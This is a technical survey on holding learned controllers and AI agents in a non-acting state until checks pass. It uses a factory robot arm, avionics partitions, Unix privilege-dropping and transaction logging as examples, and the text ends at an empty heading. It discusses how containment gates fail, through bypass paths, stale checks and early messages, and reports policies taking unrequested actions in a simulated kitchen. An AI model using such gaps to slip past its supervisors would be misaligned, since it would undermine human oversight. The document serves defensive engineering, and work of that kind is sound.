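# Holding learned controllers in a non-acting state until pre-deployment checks pass

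## Preparation, action and the check between them

A learned controller, or policy, is a trained model that maps observations to commands for a machine or a computer system. It may steer a robot arm from camera images, keep a drone level, or edit files and send messages as part of an AI agent. Engineers replace these models often. Each new model may behave badly, and nobody can tell by reading its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training produced. Someone has to run the model and check its output, preferably before it can cause damage.

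A common approach splits start-up into preparation and action. During preparation, the controller is loaded, configured, connected and tested, but it may not act. Something outside the controller gives it the power to act only after the checks pass. Operating systems and ordinary robot software use the same arrangement for components that involve no machine learning. Whether it amounts to a guarantee for a learned controller depends on details that are easiest to see in a single case.

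### A new policy for a robot arm

Suppose a factory arm picks metal brackets out of a bin and sets them in a tray. At two in the morning, with the line at a standstill, an update server sends it a new policy. The arm must not move until the policy has passed its checks. Roughly this happens before the first motion:

1. The arm's computer saves the new weights to disk and loads them into memory, together with scaling factors and camera calibration.
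2. The control program connects to the cameras, the joint sensors and the motor drives.
3. A checking program compares the inputs and outputs that the policy expects with those of the arm: the number of joints, the units, whether a command means a position or a speed.
4. The model runs on camera images and computes commands.
5. The checking program compares those commands with limits on position, speed and force.

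Real deployment software follows a similar order. *Nautilus* (2026) describes a system that connects robot policies to benchmarks and physical robots. The system compares the policy's specification with the robot's, including the names and data types of the observations, the shape of the actions and the control mode, and can block the run if they don't match. Tests of increasing realism follow, including whether the server responds, whether a reset and a single step work, and whether the observations are finite numbers.

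None of the five steps should move anything, but some of them can. Loading weights changes nothing outside the computer, as long as the old file is kept. Connecting is riskier because, on some machines, opening the link to a motor drive releases a brake or starts a calibration move. Running the model is harmless only while its commands go to a file and not to the drive. Even a routine test may involve motion, because a "reset" that only reloads the scene in a simulator drives the joints to a start pose on a real arm.

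The motors may already have power during preparation. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) includes a start-up guide in which the robot begins on a hoist with its motors powered. Operators launch the control software from a command line, set the robot down, and press buttons in an interface to take it into a standing preparation state and then into walking. Once the software is running, the move to walking depends on these button presses, not on switching on motor power.

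### The terms

An *actuator* is a part that turns commands into physical effects, such as the arm's joint motors, brakes and gripper. A *side effect* is any change a step causes besides the result it computes. For example, if running the model produces a list of numbers and also makes the gripper twitch, the twitch is a side effect.

Some side effects are easy to undo. In *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint on AI agents, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) list three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write that state back without help, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the change. An empty arm that swings left in a locked cell and then swings back is close to a *reversible* case. Dropping a bracket into a running press is an *irreversible action*, meaning one whose effect on the outside world the system cannot undo. *Task-State Governance*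 (2026) adds a middle class for effects that a later action can offset but not erase, such as a mistaken notification followed by a cancellation.

Reversibility labels are less reliable than they look. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 software tools that agents use. One of them then reviewed 148 of these, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of the reviewed ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 classed the tool's effects as harder to undo. The disagreement isn't an error rate, because neither set of ratings is known to be correct, but it makes the labels a poor basis for letting "reversible" steps run unchecked. Undoing a step can also do damage. In the same preprint's database tests, removing a table that an agent had created also deleted a row that had been added later.

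*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) puts a check before every step in which a software agent changes something, reversible or not, because an undo path may not exist. Steps that only read need no check. In the factory, the same rule would let cameras and joint sensors run freely but hold every motor command, even one that looks harmless, until it passes a check.

In the *non-acting state*, the component sits in memory, ready for checks, but its outputs have no outside effect. In the example, the policy computes joint commands from live images, and the commands go into a log. *Managed nodes* (Biggs and Foote, 2015) proposed a similar state for components of ROS 2, a robot software framework. The *activation gate* is the one point at which the component can start acting, for instance a software switch that connects the policy's output to the motor drives. The *supervisor* is the program or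 person outside the component that opens and closes the gate, in the example a separate safety computer or the night technician. The supervisor can approve or refuse activation, and *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) also allows conditional activation and referral to a human reviewer.

Tests can be open-loop or closed-loop. In an *open-loop test*, the controller's outputs do not affect its later inputs. For example, the technician plays a camera recording to the policy, and the next image is the same whatever the policy commands. In a *closed-loop test*, the outputs change what the controller observes next. For example, the policy's commands move a simulated arm, and the simulator draws the next image based on the arm's new position. A closed-loop test can show where a policy's own mistakes would lead it, which an open-loop test cannot, and it does not require real motion.

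### What a guarantee needs

The claim that the arm was safe during the checks, and that the checks show it is safe now, can be wrong in several ways.

*Containment* is the condition that no path to an outside effect bypasses the gate. For example, a supervisor might block the command stream to the joint motors while the gripper remains on a separate service connection that a technician added for calibration two years ago. If the new control program opens the gripper through that connection at start-up, the gripper drops the bracket it is holding even though the gate is shut. Establishing containment therefore requires a complete list of paths, however many times the gate has successfully blocked the main one.

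*Relevance* requires that the check results predict behaviour after activation. Suppose the checking program feeds the policy a thousand images and confirms that each command is a finite number within the limits. If the sign of the gripper command is reversed, the policy still passes, because "open" and "close" are both within the limits, but after activation it lets go of every bracket it should grip. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, mentions this kind of sign error as enough to invalidate an otherwise correct prediction. A cryptographic signature on the file would not help either. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) points out that, for packages that extend AI agents, a signature shows that someone endorsed the content but not how the content behaves.

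Better tests also have limits. *ROBOGATE* (2026) gives a checklist for learned pick-and-place policies: running the full test suite over the target robot's range of conditions, meeting the thresholds on five measures at once, consulting a risk model, and reviewing known failures. The operating limits it derives for its Franka arm include a friction coefficient above 0.49 and objects lighter than 0.94 kg. If the factory switches to 1.2 kg brackets, a good score on light ones predicts little about how the policy will handle the heavier ones. Some quantities also cannot be checked without motion. *Physical AI* lists gripper friction, camera exposure and the stopping response of the complete machine among the things only physical trials can show.

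*Freshness* is the condition that neither what was checked nor its surroundings have changed by the time of activation. At 2:10 the policy passes. At 2:20 the update server replaces the weights with a newer file of the same name, and at six the arm restarts and loads the newer file. The checks were sound, but they were run on a different policy from the one now loaded. Computer security calls this kind of gap *time of check to time of use*. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) defines it for AI agents that operate web browsers. The agent chooses an action from what it observes at a check time $t_c$, and the action takes effect at a later use time $t_u$. If the page changes in between, the same click can land on a different button.

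Opportunities for this are common. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examined 66 agent tasks and found a possible gap of this sort in 56. The count excludes tasks with a single tool call, where no such gap can occur, and it covers opportunities for attack, not successful attacks.

The usual remedy is to freeze whatever passed the checks. In Metere's scheme, the content of a package cannot change during a session, and an approved modification creates a new package that needs verification again. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) applies the same rule to robots: a change to any safety-relevant component creates a new unit that must be assessed. For the arm, the freeze has to cover more than the weights. *Physical AI* includes preprocessing, the program that translates model outputs into commands, controller settings, firmware and calibration in the release, and warns that new weights with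 an old action convention can produce unintended movement. A checksum on all these files would detect the 2:20 replacement but not a change in the arm's surroundings, such as a cleaner moving the bin twenty centimetres at five o'clock.

These conditions conflict to some extent. A policy is easiest to contain when it is tested far from the arm, on a server with no connection to the factory, but tests there are also the hardest to make relevant. A long, thorough test campaign makes the results more relevant but leaves more time for things to change.

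### Denying the means and catching the output

There are two basic ways to keep a component from acting while it is in memory. One is for a supervisor to deny it the means to act. In a factory, this can mean simply cutting power to the motors, or withholding the permission a program needs before the drives accept its commands. Metere's scheme does something similar in software. Each package must declare the capabilities it will use, and the runtime blocks all others, even if the package's instructions call for them.

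Withholding the means to act, such as motor power, works even if the supervisor does not understand the commands, because no command has any effect when the motors have no power. However, the checks cannot cover anything that depends on the missing means. For example, they cannot show whether an unpowered arm would follow its commands accurately. Restoring power is also unchecked, because it happens after the checks and just before the first motion.

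A supervisor can instead *catch the output*. The component stays connected and runs normally, but something between it and the actuators stores, discards or filters what it produces. Metere's scheme, for example, holds reversible file changes in a memory buffer until the runtime commits them or rolls them back. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) describes a more selective filter, a safety layer by Thumm and Althoff for a robot arm that works next to a person. It lets an action through only if the arm could still come to a full stop before the person could enter its range, and otherwise stops the arm. Their arm was learning in simulation, with recorded human motion, and it was meant to move. Before activation, the filter can be much simpler because it should block everything.

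Catching the output lets the supervisor examine the most important evidence, the commands that the policy computes from live images with every connection in place. But the catch protects only the paths on which it sits, so the forgotten gripper connection would remain unprotected. Opening the gate also needs care, because queued commands could all go out at once. If a filter corrects commands instead of blocking them, the arm may behave well because of the filter, and the good behavior may be wrongly attributed to the policy. *Physical AI* therefore recommends separate records of what the model proposed and what the controller applied.

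The factory can use both methods, turning the motor power off and sending the commands to a log. A mistake in the list of command paths then does no harm until the power returns.

### Why self-restraint is weaker

The remaining option is to rely on the component itself. It may be prompted to wait, have a "disabled" flag in its own code, or have been trained on examples of holding still. One problem is that the checks exist because nobody yet knows whether the new policy behaves as intended, which includes staying still when told to. A fault that makes the policy unfit to move may also break its ability to wait.

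*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether vision-language-action policies, models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, stay still when the instruction is empty. Six policies each ran from 200 starting positions in a simulated kitchen. None of the 1,200 episodes met the criterion for restraint, which required the arm to stay within 5 cm, touch nothing and complete no task. Five of the six policies completed tasks that nobody had requested, in 30.5 to 94 percent of their episodes. This is unsurprising given how the policies are trained. Each demonstration starts with an instruction and ends when the task is complete, and some data pipelines delete the moments without motion, so the training data contains no examples of waiting.

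Jang and colleagues put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction, but it stopped none of the six policies. Three completed more unrequested tasks than without it. For a fourth, SmolVLA, the success rate on genuine instructions fell from 75.5 to 1 percent.

Training a model to stay still worked somewhat better. The researchers fine-tuned one model three times, changing only the random seed, with about 15 percent of its instructions replaced by empty, neutral or random text and paired with a target of no motion. On inputs that named no task, the resulting policies almost never touched anything, but small motions sometimes added up and made the arm drift. The arm stayed in place in 87.5 to 100 percent of episodes for one seed, depending on the input, and in 1 to 57 percent for another. When the instruction named an object that was not in the scene, all three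 policies started moving every time.

The policies could not keep the arm still on their own, but when a separate program replaced their commands with "no motion", the arm shifted by a few millimetres at most over 300 steps. The rule that decided when to impose this hold was less reliable. It compared the policy's planned movement with the one it would make for an empty instruction. For one policy, π0.5, the rule froze the arm on 22 percent of genuine instructions and let 34 percent of nonsense ones through.

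These results come from one simulated kitchen layout, with no real robot, so the percentages will not carry over to the bracket-picking arm. Jang and colleagues conclude that the guarantee must come from outside the policy. That conclusion depends less on the exact figures than on the failure of every attempt at self-restraint on some inputs. The factory supervisor also has an easier task than their program had. Before activation, it does not need to tell genuine instructions from nonsense ones, because it holds the arm still for both.

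## Start-up modes and access rights in operating systems

An operating system controls which programs get processor time, memory and access to devices, so it can hold back a learned controller without the model's cooperation. Two existing mechanisms roughly separate preparation from action. Avionics operating systems start every application in an initialization mode, and general-purpose systems let a program give up access rights once it has started. Both need additions to serve as an activation gate.

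### Partition modes in ARINC 653

Newer airliners run several functions on a shared computer instead of giving each function its own. ARINC 653 is the standard interface between the applications that perform these functions and the operating system. SAE's *Avionics Application Software Standard Interface, Part 0, Overview of ARINC 653* (2025) divides the standard into parts, including one on required services and one on tests of conformity. In ARINC 653, a *partition* is an application with its own memory and fixed slots of processor time. It contains one or more processes, which are tasks that the kernel (the core of the operating system) schedules individually.

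Each partition is in one of four modes:

- COLD_START is initialization from scratch, for example after power-up.
- WARM_START is also initialization, but some memory contents from before the restart may still be in place.
- NORMAL is regular operation, in which the kernel schedules the partition's processes.
- IDLE means that the partition has shut down.

*Event-based Formalization of Safety-critical Operating System Standards* (2015) restates the standard as logical conditions. Unless a partition is in NORMAL mode, none of its processes may be ready, running or suspended, and a partition in IDLE mode has no processes.

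However, some application code runs before the partition enters NORMAL mode. SYSGO's vendor guide *arinc 653* describes a start-up in which the kernel calls the application's main function in COLD_START mode and locks pre-emption, so no other process in the partition can interrupt it. A learned controller could load its weights in this function and even run the model on test images.

The main function also creates everything the partition will use later. *Requirements*, a catalogue of ARINC 653 services from the Russian research institute ISPRAS, allows a partition to create processes, buffers, semaphores and *ports* (the connection points for messages to other partitions) only during initialization. Cheptsov and Khoroshilov (2023) explain in *Robust Resource Partitioning Approach for ARINC 653 RTOS* that the developer must also declare each port in a configuration file.

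This helps with containment because the file lists every message path out of the partition, including any connection like the factory's forgotten gripper service. Direct hardware access has to be checked separately. Cheptsov and Khoroshilov's design computes each partition's memory permissions before launch and keeps them fixed. If those permissions covered a motor drive's control registers, the partition could write to them in COLD_START as well as in NORMAL.

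The ban on creating new objects does less to keep the check results current, because the weights are in ordinary data memory and the partition's own code can still overwrite them in NORMAL mode.

*A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics* (Di Vito, 1998), a report for NASA, requires that software in a partition be unable to tamper with the kernel or bypass it to reach the hardware. Its assumptions do not include similar protection between processes in the same partition, so a checking program has no protection from a policy that shares its partition.

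### Who opens the gate

In ARINC 653, a partition requests the move to NORMAL by calling the SET_PARTITION_MODE service when it has finished initializing. The kernel then sets the deadlines of the partition's processes and starts scheduling them. The same call can shut the partition down or restart it, but it cannot change the mode of any other partition. *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels* (2017) notes that moving from COLD_START to WARM_START is forbidden.

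The checks on such a request can be minimal. In POK, an open-source ARINC 653 kernel, the function in *partition.c* (2009) rejects a request if it names an unknown mode, the current mode or the forbidden warm start. It also rejects every request for COLD_START, although the standard allows one. It passes all other requests to the kernel core without testing whether the application has finished initializing or whether a policy has passed its checks.

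A partition can therefore activate itself before the supervisor has approved it. Its main function could wait for that approval. This still relies on the partition to hold itself back, but it is better than relying on a learned policy not to act, because the waiting is done by a few lines of ordinary code that an engineer can read and test.

A supervisor outside a partition needs services beyond those the standard requires. Masmano, Valiente and colleagues point out in *LithOS* that the standard gives a partition no way to start, stop or reset another. Their operating system adds calls to do this for privileged partitions. It also supports switching among several processor schedules, which is an extended service of the standard. In their example, the initialization schedule gives each of four partitions 20 ms in every 100 ms. A privileged partition then requests an operational schedule, which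 takes effect at the end of the current cycle. Both operational schedules omit one of the four partitions.

A supervisor could keep a new policy's partition off the operational schedule until the policy passes its checks. But nobody can test the policy while its partition has no processor time, because it cannot compute commands. The tests have to run during initialization, when the partition has processor time and may also have working ports.

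### Sending messages before NORMAL

Initialization is a non-acting state only if the partition cannot send messages that could cause another partition to act. ARINC 653 ports connect to other partitions, and one of those may drive an actuator.

The evidence suggests that a partition can send messages as soon as it has created its ports, since its main function is running and it holds the port identifiers. For a write to a *sampling port*, which keeps only the latest message, ISPRAS lists errors for invalid parameters and for a conflict with the configuration, but none for being in the wrong mode. The calls that create ports do have such an error, INVALID_MODE.

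The rule for *queuing ports*, which store messages in order, is less clear. A send to one can return INVALID_MODE, but the catalogue lists error codes without the conditions that trigger them. Its other entries suggest that during initialization the kernel would refuse a send to a full queue, which would have to wait, but accept one to a queue with room. Apart from calls that create objects, the services for communication inside a partition return INVALID_MODE only where a call may have to wait, such as taking a message from an empty buffer, and not for calls such as signalling an event. Pre-emption is locked during initialization, so a waiting call could not hand over to another process. INVALID_MODE must have other causes too, because reading a sampling port can also return it and never involves waiting.

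A particular kernel may be stricter. *A Formal Specification of Operating System based on ARINC 653* (2022) models two sets of kernel services, PART and ALL, and the full set becomes available only when process scheduling starts. An engineer relying on this restriction would have to confirm that PART excludes port writes. Reading the source code is rarely an option, because very few open-source systems comply with the standard and proprietary ones restrict access to kernel internals, according to *Towards a Lightweight ARINC-653 Research Platform Based on a Nanokernel* (Lefebvre, Ould-Bachir and Gohring de Magalhaes, 2026). It is easier to run a test that writes a recognizable message from the main function and checks whether it reaches the receiving partition.

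Without such a test, it is safest to assume that a partition in COLD_START can send. A command in a queuing port stays there until the receiver takes it, so a command left over from a test run could reach the motor partition much later. A sampling port has a maximum message age. The receiver gets a flag that marks older messages as invalid, but it could still act on them if it doesn't check the flag.

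The operating system's supplier could also be asked to commit to an answer in writing. The *Handbook for Real-Time Operating Systems Integration and Component Integration Considerations* (Krodel and Romanski, 2008) already lists partition modes among the commitments that companies working on a shared avionics computer make to each other.

### Programs that give up rights

On general-purpose operating systems, a program starts with the rights of the user who launched it. A well-designed program opens the files and connections it needs and then gives up the rights it no longer needs, so an attacker who takes it over later can do little with it.

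OpenBSD's *pledge* system call lets a program restrict its own operations. The program lists the categories of operations it will still use, such as basic input and output on files already open. If it attempts anything else, the kernel normally kills it. Later calls can shorten the list but not extend it.

*Capsicum*, a part of FreeBSD, controls access through *file descriptors*, the numbers a program uses to refer to its open files, sockets and devices. Once a program enters capability mode, it can no longer open a file by its full path or connect to a network address. It can use only the descriptors it already holds and others derived from them. No system call lets a program leave capability mode, and its child processes inherit the mode.

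On Linux, a process can install a *seccomp* filter, a small program that the kernel runs on each of the process's system calls to decide whether to allow it. The process can add filters later but not remove any. If two filters return different results, the kernel applies the stricter one.

All of these mechanisms can only remove rights, but activating a controller requires granting one. Suppose the factory's inference process, the program that runs the policy, starts with access to the motors and installs a filter that blocks it from using them. The filter keeps the policy from moving the motors, but nobody can remove it after the checks. The technician could start a second process without the filter, but that process would have to load the weights again and might load the file that the update server swapped in at 2:20.

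On OpenBSD, if a pledged program keeps the right to run other programs, any program it launches starts without restrictions unless the first program set a list of permitted operations for it in advance. This would be a containment failure for a controller under test, so the inference process should give up this right as well.

A restricted program has to get the access from a trusted process that already has it. The restrictions limit what the program can obtain for itself but still let it accept an open descriptor from another process. With pledge, the program has to keep the "recvfd" category, and with seccomp, the filter has to allow the call that receives messages. In capability mode, the program only needs a socket that it already holds.

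### Passing the motor device to the policy

On Unix-like systems, a motor drive can appear as a *device file*, say `/dev/arm`. A program opens the file, gets a descriptor and writes commands to it. For the factory's new policy, the start-up could go like this:

1. The administrator sets the file permissions so that only the supervisor's user account can open `/dev/arm`. The inference process runs under a different account.
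2. The supervisor creates a pair of connected local sockets, keeps one end and starts the inference process with the other. It passes on no other descriptors.
3. The inference process loads the weights and opens the cameras. It then gives up the right to open files, make network connections and start programs.
4. The policy computes commands from camera images, and the inference process sends them through the socket. The supervisor checks them. The process cannot write to the motors because it has no descriptor for them.
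5. When the checks have passed, the supervisor opens `/dev/arm` for writing and sends the open descriptor through the socket.
6. The inference process writes its next commands to the device.

The descriptor number identifies the device only within the supervisor's process, because each process has its own table of open files. The supervisor therefore attaches the descriptor to the message in a special field, which Unix systems call SCM_RIGHTS. The kernel then adds an entry for the same open device to the recipient's table.

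This design does well on freshness because the process that passed the checks is the one that acts, with the same weights still in memory. Replacing the file at 2:20 therefore has no effect until the next restart. However, some programs map the weight file into memory instead of copying it, and overwriting the file in place can then change the running model.

Containment depends on the first three steps. If the drive also accepts commands over the network and the process opened a network connection before giving up its rights, that connection will still work afterward. Step 5 also needs care if opening the device releases the arm's brake.

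The tests also don't cover the small piece of code that writes to the device. Until step 6, every command went to the supervisor's socket, so this code first runs when the motors are live. A mistake in its byte order or units would not show up before then.

### Taking the access back

Suppose the arm starts dropping brackets and the technician wants to withdraw the policy's access. Closing the supervisor's descriptor is not enough, because the inference process still has a working one. Changing the file permissions does not help either, because the kernel checks them when a program opens the file, not on every write.

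Linux has no general call for revoking a file descriptor held by another process, but some drivers provide their own. For example, the Linux interface for keyboards and mice can revoke a program's existing access, and desktop systems use this when they switch between users. The BSD systems have a `revoke` call for certain device files. A motor driver would need a comparable function.

Killing the inference process closes its descriptor, but copies stay open in its child processes and in any other process it sent the descriptor to. Killing the process also interrupts the policy mid-movement, and the arm may then stop or continue at the last commanded speed, depending on the drive.

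A small forwarding program avoids most of this by keeping the only descriptor for `/dev/arm`, while the inference process gets only a socket connection to that program. The forwarder copies each command to the device while the gate is open and discards commands after the supervisor closes it. The inference process, and any other process with a copy of its connection, can keep sending commands, but they won't reach the device.

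With a forwarder, the supervisor no longer has to pass a device descriptor. The inference process can connect from the start, and the forwarder logs its commands until the gate opens. The policy's output code is then the same before and after activation. Engineers still have to test the forwarder's final write to the device, but they can do that once, with a simple known command instead of a new policy.

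The forwarder has to run under a different account from the inference process, which might otherwise be able to interfere with it. When the gate opens, the forwarder must discard any commands still waiting in the socket rather than release them late, as some systems do with held output, because a motor command computed from an old image is useless. Forwarding delays every command, so engineers have to check that the delay fits within the control cycle.

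ARINC 653 can support the same layout. The policy runs in its own partition in NORMAL mode, and a second partition holds the forwarder and controls the motor output. If the configuration file gives the policy no other route to the motors, messages sent during initialization reach only the forwarder, which discards them.

### Commands that the kernel lets through

The kernel checks whether a process may write to a device, but not whether the command makes sense. Suppose each command to the arm contains seven joint speeds of eight bytes each, or 56 bytes in total. The kernel handles a gentle movement and one that rams the tray the same way, as 56-byte writes to the same descriptor. A seccomp filter cannot tell them apart either, because it receives the descriptor number, the length and the memory address of the data, but cannot read the data at that address.

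Isolation between partitions has the same limit. Di Vito considered a strict security definition under which one program must have no influence on what another computes. He found this too strong for avionics, where partitions have to exchange data, and based his model on a weaker condition that allows controlled communication. A harmful command sent over a permitted channel does not violate such a condition.

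The forwarder can read the commands, so it can enforce limits on speed and position. A movement within those limits may still be unsafe, depending on the arm's pose and what is around it, for example if a cleaner has moved the bin. The reversed gripper command also passes these limit checks. To catch that error, a test has to compare the command with what the gripper should be doing at that moment.

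## Systems that hold back output until it can be released

The factory's forwarder discards any commands a policy issues before activation. Databases and fault-tolerant computers more often keep such output and release it once some condition is met. Their designers have studied that condition since at least the early 1980s, and many of their findings apply to an activation gate, including one case in which holding output back does not work.

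### Real actions and the cash machine

A database *transaction* is a group of actions that succeeds or fails as a whole. If it *commits*, its effects last through later failures. If it *aborts*, none of them survive. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, sorted actions by whether a system can take them back:

- *Unprotected* actions need no undoing. Writing to a temporary file is one.
- *Protected* actions, such as ordinary database updates, are ones that the system can undo, and must undo if the transaction aborts.
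- *Real* actions are ones that nothing can undo. Gray's examples include operating cash dispensers and airplane wings.

Gray and Andreas Reuter kept this division in their 1993 textbook, *Transaction Processing*.

A protected action takes effect at once and leaves a log record from which the system can reverse it. A real action at first produces only the log record, and the system carries it out after the commit. Suppose a customer with 500 euros in the bank asks a cash machine for 100:

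1. The machine stores the request in a temporary file.
2. The bank's computer changes the balance from 500 to 400 and logs both values.
3. It adds "dispense 100, number 7312" to the log. The dispenser does not move.
4. It writes a commit record to the log.
5. The dispenser pays out and stores the number 7312.

If the computer crashes before step 4, the recovery program restores the 500 euros, and no money has left the machine. If it crashes between steps 4 and 5, the recovery program finds the committed instruction and carries it out for the first time. A dispenser that has already stored the number 7312 ignores a repeat, so it doesn't pay twice.

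The power can still fail in the short time after the notes slide out and before the dispenser stores the number. The log then doesn't show whether the customer has the money, so someone has to count the remaining notes.

In the bracket-picking example, the commit record corresponds to the activation gate. The recovery step does not carry over, because a bank can still pay out after a restart, but the forwarder has to discard old motor commands. A commit also certifies only that the written rules were met, such as the rule that no balance may fall below zero.

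### The output commit problem

Long-running programs face a related problem when they crash. Many regularly save a *checkpoint*, a copy of their state, and restart from the latest one. In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues point out that the outside world cannot go back with them. For example, a printer cannot take back a character it has printed. The *output commit problem* is therefore to ensure, before sending any output, that the system can recover the state that produced it, whatever fails later.

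Suppose the arm's computer saves a checkpoint at 2:00:00. Five seconds later a sensor reports that the tray is full, and the policy puts the next bracket in a second tray. The computer crashes at 2:00:06 and restarts from the checkpoint, with no record of the sensor's message. In the restored state, the first tray still has room and the second is empty, but the second tray actually holds a bracket.

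The system could save a checkpoint before every output, but that adds a lot of overhead. Alternatively, it could log every event that the program could not reproduce by itself, such as an incoming message, and replay these events in their original order after a crash. For a learned policy, the log would have to include the camera images and, if the policy samples its actions, the random numbers.

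*Pessimistic* logging makes a program wait until an event is safely in the log before the event's effects are visible outside the program. A program that uses *optimistic* logging continues running while events are still being logged, and only its output to the outside world has to wait. Robert Strom and Shaula Yemini described an optimistic method in 1985. The patent *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system* allows a message to be released once all the messages that causally led to it are in stable storage.

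This rule ensures that the system can account for its output after a crash, but not that the output is correct. A reversed gripper command satisfies the rule if the images it was computed from were properly logged. An activation gate can use the same mechanism, but it needs a stricter condition for release.

### An operating system that buffers output

Nightingale, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2006), in *Rethink the Sync*, built output holding into Linux to speed up programs that have to wait for the disk. In their file system, xsyncfs, a program that saves a file continues without waiting for the data to reach the disk. The kernel marks the program as dependent on unsaved data and buffers anything it then sends to the screen, the network or another external device. The kernel releases this output once the data is on disk. They call this *external synchrony*, because an outside observer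 sees the same output as if the program had waited for each save.

If a marked program writes to a pipe or a file, any program that reads from it becomes marked too. The kernel cannot detect individual reads of shared memory, so it treats every program with read access as having read everything. The system saves immediately when it has buffered output, and otherwise every five seconds.

The performance overhead of xsyncfs was low. On PostMark, a benchmark that creates, reads and deletes many small files, it came within 7 percent of the usual Linux setting, which does not wait for the disk and can lose data. It was more than a hundred times faster than the setting that both waits for the disk and protects against power failure. On a software build with a lot of screen output, the difference from the usual setting was 3 percent. The researchers also cut the power during continuous writing and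 compared the disk with messages that a second computer had received. With xsyncfs, every write reported in those messages was on the disk.

The spreading marks are the most useful part for containment. The factory's forwarder covers only the path from the policy to the motors. If a reporting program reads the policy's logged commands and sends instructions based on them to a conveyor, the forwarder does not intercept those instructions. A kernel that tracks dependencies would hold both the policy's commands and the reporting program's instructions.

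Motor commands fit this design less well. When the kernel cannot trace the consequences of a call, it blocks the program until the data is on disk. The researchers' example is `ioctl`, a general-purpose call through which many device drivers take their commands. Output also typically waits for one disk save, a delay that a person at a screen rarely notices but that matters for motor control. One rotation of the test machines' 7,200 rpm disks took 8.3 milliseconds, most of the cycle of a controller that sends a command every 10 milliseconds.

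### Validation at commit

While a system holds output back, the facts behind it can change. The factory's policy passed its checks at 2:10, and the update server replaced the weights at 2:20. Locking the files until six would prevent this but would also block every legitimate update for nearly four hours.

In 1981, H. T. Kung and John Robinson proposed optimistic concurrency control for databases as an alternative to locking. A transaction reads and computes on private copies. Before it writes, a *validation* step tests whether other transactions have changed anything it read. If they have, the transaction starts again.

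One way to do this is with version counters. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, use them for the tool calls of AI agents: each resource has a counter that goes up by one with every committed write, and the system compares the counters at commit with those at the time of reading. In the factory, the supervisor would make this comparison at six:

| Item | Version during the checks | Version at activation |
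|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | 3 | 4 |
| Camera calibration | 8 | 8 |
| Speed limits | 5 | 5 |

The weights differ, so the gate stays shut and the checks run again on version 4. If all three versions match next time, the supervisor opens the gate. The comparison and the opening must be a single step that no update can interrupt, or a shorter version of the earlier gap will remain between them.

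The counters, like a checksum, don't detect the cleaner moving the bin. The supervisor has to check for such changes directly, for instance by locating the bin with the camera just before activation and comparing its position with where it was during the tests.

Validation can also fail repeatedly. In one of Mohammadi and colleagues' tests, several agents tried to change the same customer order. Validation rejected three writes per run with four agents and seven with eight. When each agent instead held a lock only during individual calls, the same numbers of conflicting writes went through, so the rejections were correct. Somebody still had to redo the work. If a factory changes its settings every hour and the checks take four hours, no policy will ever pass validation.

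### When the next action depends on the last

Holding output back assumes that the program can finish its work without seeing the effects. A controller usually cannot. Suppose the arm stands at position $x_0 = 0$ cm on a rail and has to reach a tray at 10 cm. In each cycle, the policy looks at the camera and commands a move of half the remaining distance:

$$u_t = 0.5\,(10 - x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$$

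Suppose a camera shows a policy that an arm is 10 cm from a tray, and the policy commands the arm to move half the remaining distance each cycle. If the arm acts on each command, it moves 5, 2.5, 1.25 and 0.625 cm, reaching 9.375 cm after four cycles. If a buffer holds the commands, the camera shows the arm at 0 every time, so the policy commands 5 cm four times. Released together, these commands move the arm 20 cm, which is 10 cm past the tray. Nothing is wrong with the policy, but the buffer has turned a closed loop into an open one, so after the first command the recorded output no longer shows what the policy would have done if the arm had moved.

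External synchrony avoids deadlock because it releases output once the data is on disk, which requires nothing from outside the computer. When a program sends a request to another computer, the kernel saves the data and releases the request, so the reply can arrive. A system that holds output until it has checked the whole task can deadlock. The first action waits for the check, while the check waits for later actions that the program cannot choose until it sees the first action's result.

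A system that holds back output can sometimes supply an imitation of its result. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies an AI agent's file changes to a shadow copy and uses that copy for the agent's later reads. The agent can then edit a program, run it and correct it before any change reaches the real files. This works well because a copy of a file behaves like the file. The equivalent for a robot arm is a simulator, and its accuracy limits how reliable the checks are.

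The gate could also check and release commands one at a time. This keeps the control loop closed, but the arm starts moving before the policy has generated most of its commands. That may be a sensible way to supervise a policy in operation, but it does not keep the policy in a non-acting state.

### Compensation and its limits

The usual solution is to let each step take effect and reverse the completed steps if a later one fails. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem called a long transaction built this way a *saga*. Gray had already described the idea using the example of a travel agent who books flights, a car and a hotel. Each company treats the booking it accepts as final, so the agent cannot abort it and has to run a *compensating transaction*, in this case a cancellation. Gray proposed that every step log the name and details of its cancellation. As a last resort, the compensating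 transaction could send a person a message asking for help.

Compensation has to account for changes others have made in the meantime. Suppose a program takes 100 euros from a balance of 500, a customer then deposits 50, and the program has to reverse its withdrawal. Restoring the old value of 500 would wipe out the deposit, while adding 100 to the current 450 gives the correct 550. Gray suggested logging the difference instead of the old value where updates are additions and subtractions, but he noted that nobody knew how far this method would generalize.

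Compensation, which uses a later action to undo an earlier one, does not work for most physical effects, such as a bracket crushed in the press. Even moving a robot arm back is a new physical action, and someone may have entered its path since the first movement. If the policy is at fault, a different controller has to move the arm back. Compensation also cannot recall a message that someone has already read.

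The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) covers 435 works on AI agents, of which only 27 expose any mechanism for rolling back.

### Transactions for AI agents

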